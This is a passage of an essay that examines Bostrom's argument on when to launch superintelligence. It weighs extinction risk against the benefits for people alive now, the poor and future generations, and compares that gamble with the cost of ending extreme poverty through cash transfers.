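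Much of this hurry comes from the assumption that each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying every year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. The model's figure is over three times as high because it assumes the same constant risk for everyone, whereas most people are young enough to have a very small one. With the real death rate, and some allowance for today's population growing older, the same reasoning implies waiting until the risk from AI falls to roughly 6 to 8 per cent. If that risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is about ten years instead of eight months.

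Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers, which are only illustrations. But much of the disagreement is about the difference between months and a decade.

His more detailed models include a discount on later years and periods in which safety research speeds up or slows down. In these models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers learn most once they can test the system itself. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

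### Barnett's case against delay

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, criticised the usual argument for developing AI slowly, that protecting an enormous future matters more than getting AI's benefits a few years earlier. Barnett points out that an asteroid could end civilisation, but AI systems that killed us might carry it on. If those systems had lives worth living, someone who wants as much welfare as possible, and doesn't mind who has it, would see our extinction by AI as a much smaller loss than our extinction by asteroid. He concludes that many supporters of delay are really relying on a preference for the human species.

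Barnett doesn't claim to know that such systems would be conscious or have good lives. If there were a 50% chance that they would feel nothing, and they otherwise did as well as we would have, our extinction would still on average destroy half of the future's enormous value, which is enough for the usual argument for preventing extinction. But Barnett thinks an AI civilisation could also turn out much better than ours. Nobody can settle this at present, which makes his other argument, about people alive today, more important.

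He imagines a ten-year pause that lowers the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. About 68 million people would die each year, or 680 million in all. The lower risk prevents about 83 million expected deaths, so the pause seems to lead to about eight times as many deaths as it prevents.

But this assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, including deaths from old age and deaths in the poorest countries. If it would have prevented fewer than about one in eight, the pause would prevent more deaths than it allows. The result also depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of extinction. If it lowered the risk from 20 per cent to 10, it would prevent 830 million expected deaths, and so save lives overall even under Barnett's assumptions.

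### People who are poor, ill or old

Bostrom thinks that people who are poor, ill or old should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable. A man with terminal cancer can't wait ten years for a safer launch. Someone with a very hard life also has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. If we give extra weight to the worse off, as many people think we should, the best launch date is even earlier.

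According to Bostrom, people in poor countries tend to have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait for advanced AI. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because so many people in poor countries are children.

Bostrom considers the view that years beyond about seventy add little to a life, which would favour waiting to launch superintelligence. A failed launch would then be worst for the young, who haven't yet had their seventy years, and a successful one would do less for the old. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining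 year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they valued their time.

This study is also a problem for his claim that the poor have less to lose. If you would give up only one month in twelve for excellent health, a year in your present condition must be worth at least eleven twelfths of a healthy one. If poor people feel the same about their lives, and superintelligence would give them 60 years instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking is about 39 per cent. If their lives would instead become ten times as good, it is 93 per cent. The hospital patients may not have been poor, so we can't use their answers to decide which figure is right. But their answers show that outsiders can badly underestimate how much people value a difficult life, and those who do will put other people at too much risk.

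### Caring about those who come later

Leaving out future people makes a great difference to how long a delay can be justified. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom counted them and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He now treats the person-affecting view, on which only existing people matter, as one part of a more complicated morality and asks what that part implies.

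Even a little concern for future people changes the result. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the case where the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Launching after eight months gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. The reader then supposed that people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of everyone who might come later. They could wait 11 years to launch and still expect about 1,008 years each, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6 to 6.3 per cent.

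People can want humanity to survive without caring about possible people for their own sake. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, points out that existing people want their children to do well and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answers that concern for family can favor either delay or speed, since a grandmother may want to delay advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake while they may want it sooner for hers. He agrees that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't yet done.

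This wish needn't be strong to justify waiting years longer. It is enough if the wish is worth a tenth of a very long life to us. Some participants doubted that it is strong, citing falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change, and surveys by Schubert and colleagues and by Coleman and colleagues give them some support.

Another objection is that any earlier generation could have made the same argument, since its members were all going to die too. If twenty generations had each accepted a 5 per cent risk of extinction for a chance to escape death, humanity would have had about a 36 per cent chance of surviving all twenty risks. Supporters of an early launch can reply that earlier generations had no technology with a serious chance of defeating ageing, and that we would only have to take the risk once. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that superintelligence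 would extend our lives.

### A gamble with other people's lives

A heart patient decides for themselves whether to have surgery, but a few companies would decide for everyone whether to build advanced AI sooner. Bostrom replied to this objection that we can work out how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it. That is true, but it means the surgery comparison can't justify a company going ahead on its own.

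The simplest model gives the same result for an 18.6 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 18.6 per cent of people. But if a company could give everyone else a much longer life by killing about 1.5 billion people, chosen at random, almost everyone would call this monstrous, even though each person would face the same odds as from launching superintelligence. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made this comparison with 97 per cent in place of 18.6, and added that the random killing is in one way better than the launch, because it leaves survivors who can carry on human history.

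Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be worse than letting technology progress, even if the same number of people die. He added that the lottery produces very unequal results, which some people think is bad in itself. The first point helps defend a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but does little to defend the developer, who builds the system and switches it on.

Some outcomes might also be worse than death. If whoever controlled superintelligence used it to rule everyone else forever, many people could live in conditions no one would choose. Suppose that L0 is 40, L1 is 60, and the risks of extinction and permanent oppression are 5 per cent each. The gamble is then worse than not taking it if the oppression would cancel out more than 280 years of good life, which is possible if it lasts for centuries.

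One participant in the discussion replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did all the work. Another answered that some people enjoy dominating others. Bostrom worries that enforcing a worldwide ban could also lead to tyranny, so delay doesn't remove this danger. Still, a calculation that includes extinction but leaves out fates worse than death makes launching look better than it is.

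### Whether the poor would benefit

The life-expectancy rule uses an average, which can hide who gains. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires each gained 1,400 years of life and no poor person gained anything, the average human life would still lengthen by about four hours. Bostrom recognises that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves this question out of his paper.

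We can add it to the rule. Suppose that superintelligence doesn't kill everyone but has only a probability a of helping a particular poor family. If it doesn't help them, their lives go on as before. The launch lengthens their lives on average if

(1 − p) × [a × L1 + (1 − a) × L0] > L0

If the family would have 40 years of life without the benefits of advanced AI and 60 with them, it should accept an extinction risk of up to 33 per cent when it is sure to benefit. If it has a one in ten chance of benefiting, the limit falls to about 4.8 per cent, slightly below the AI researchers' estimate of the risk. If it has no chance of benefiting, it should accept no risk. Any launch exposes the poor to the full risk of extinction, while their share of the benefits depends on other people's choices.

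Most of the young children who die could be saved with cheap measures that doctors already understand. A lack of intelligence therefore isn't the main obstacle to saving them, which gives some reason to doubt that building advanced AI sooner would end poverty.

AI can help in places with few doctors or teachers. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though the study didn't show that their patients recovered better. The assistant used OpenAI's model, so OpenAI had an interest in a good result. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used a chatbot in after-school English lessons learned more than pupils who had no extra lessons, but the lessons themselves may explain part of the gain.

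These results are encouraging, but both trials used AI that was already on sale. Poor countries can have more of this help without anyone building a system that might kill everyone. To justify the extra danger, superintelligence would have to help the poor in ways that safer AI, medicine and money can't, or help them much sooner.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries where half the world's poor live. It estimates that cash payments costing $170 billion a year could cut the poverty rate there from 12 to 1 per cent.

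If officials knew exactly how poor everyone was, giving each family just enough to reach the poverty line would cost about $31 billion. Real programmes have to work out who is poor from limited information, so some money goes to people who don't need it and some families get more than the minimum. That makes the realistic cost 5.5 times as high, which is still only 19 per cent of the cost of paying everyone a basic income.

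Sahoo and colleagues estimate that ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost roughly 0.3 per cent of global output. The Stanford Graduate School of Business gives this as about $318 billion a year, or around $390 for each person now in extreme poverty. This is less than a third of the 1 per cent of output that Ord suggested spending on existential risk.

This wouldn't quite end extreme poverty. One per cent of the world's population, or 83 million people, would remain extremely poor, and the payments would have to continue every year unless the recipients' other income grew. Reaching recipients would also be difficult, because extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in a few fragile states. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* reports that about 67 per cent of the world's extremely poor people live in sub-Saharan Africa. It argues for targeted cash transfers partly because the prospects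 for private investment and growth in the fragile states are limited. Curing cancer and ageing is also a large part of Bostrom's case, and cash transfers wouldn't do that.

But the cost of ending extreme poverty itself is low enough to weaken the argument for risking extinction to build advanced AI sooner. A father who could afford to feed his children wouldn't be justified in betting their lives on a chance of making them rich. Similarly, a government that could help pay to end extreme poverty can't use its choice not to as a reason to endanger everyone, including the poor.

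A supporter of faster AI might reply that rich countries could have paid to end extreme poverty long ago and didn't, so we should compare the gamble of building AI sooner with what will really happen otherwise. This is fair to the poor, who can't make other governments pay. If AI made the world ten times richer, the cost of the same payments would fall from 0.3 per cent of its output to 0.03 per cent, and voters might be more willing to spend that. But 0.3 per cent is already a small share, and if people won't give that much now, we can't be confident that they will share the gains from superintelligence.

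Ordinary aid also reduces what poor people lose by waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines a medical advance, made without superintelligence, that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent. It might then be worth waiting 50 years for a safer launch, because most of us would live to see it. Bed nets, vaccines and cash could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If they raised a poor family's remaining years from 40 to 50, and superintelligence would still give them 60, the highest risk worth taking to get it would fall from 33 to 17 per cent.

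### If no benefit could justify any risk

Someone who thinks extinction differs in kind from poverty doesn't need these calculations. If survival has lexical priority, launching an AI that would end all poverty and disease is wrong even if it adds only a one in a trillion chance of extinction. It would also be wrong to make AI slightly riskier to get a malaria vaccine to children a year sooner.

Giving lexical priority to reducing extinction risk can also favor building superintelligence, which might protect us from engineered pandemics and other dangers. If it added 2 percentage points to the total risk of extinction but removed 3, the same principle would require us to build it, even if it made every poor person poorer. Whether the principle requires or forbids building superintelligence, the interests of the poor don't affect the decision.

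Very few people in this debate seem to accept that a tiny probability of extinction would be enough reason not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, think that building it soon would almost certainly kill us, so their argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability being enough. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent", but he says this about "the present circumstances", which leaves room for a different answer if those circumstances changed.

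An example from Barnett makes the strict view hard to hold. In one future, everyone alive gets another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two years of misery and dies in pain, but a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first future, even though humanity goes extinct in it. This suggests that they would let enough suffering outweigh humanity's survival, though not that they care little about humanity, since the second future is so terrible.

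In 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on a gamble for a better future. This principle is attractive as a warning to companies that might profit from the gamble, but taken literally it would forbid almost any powerful technology. If we apply it only to serious risks, we have to say how serious they must be, and someone whose child is dying of a disease that AI might cure can reasonably ask why the limit is where it is.
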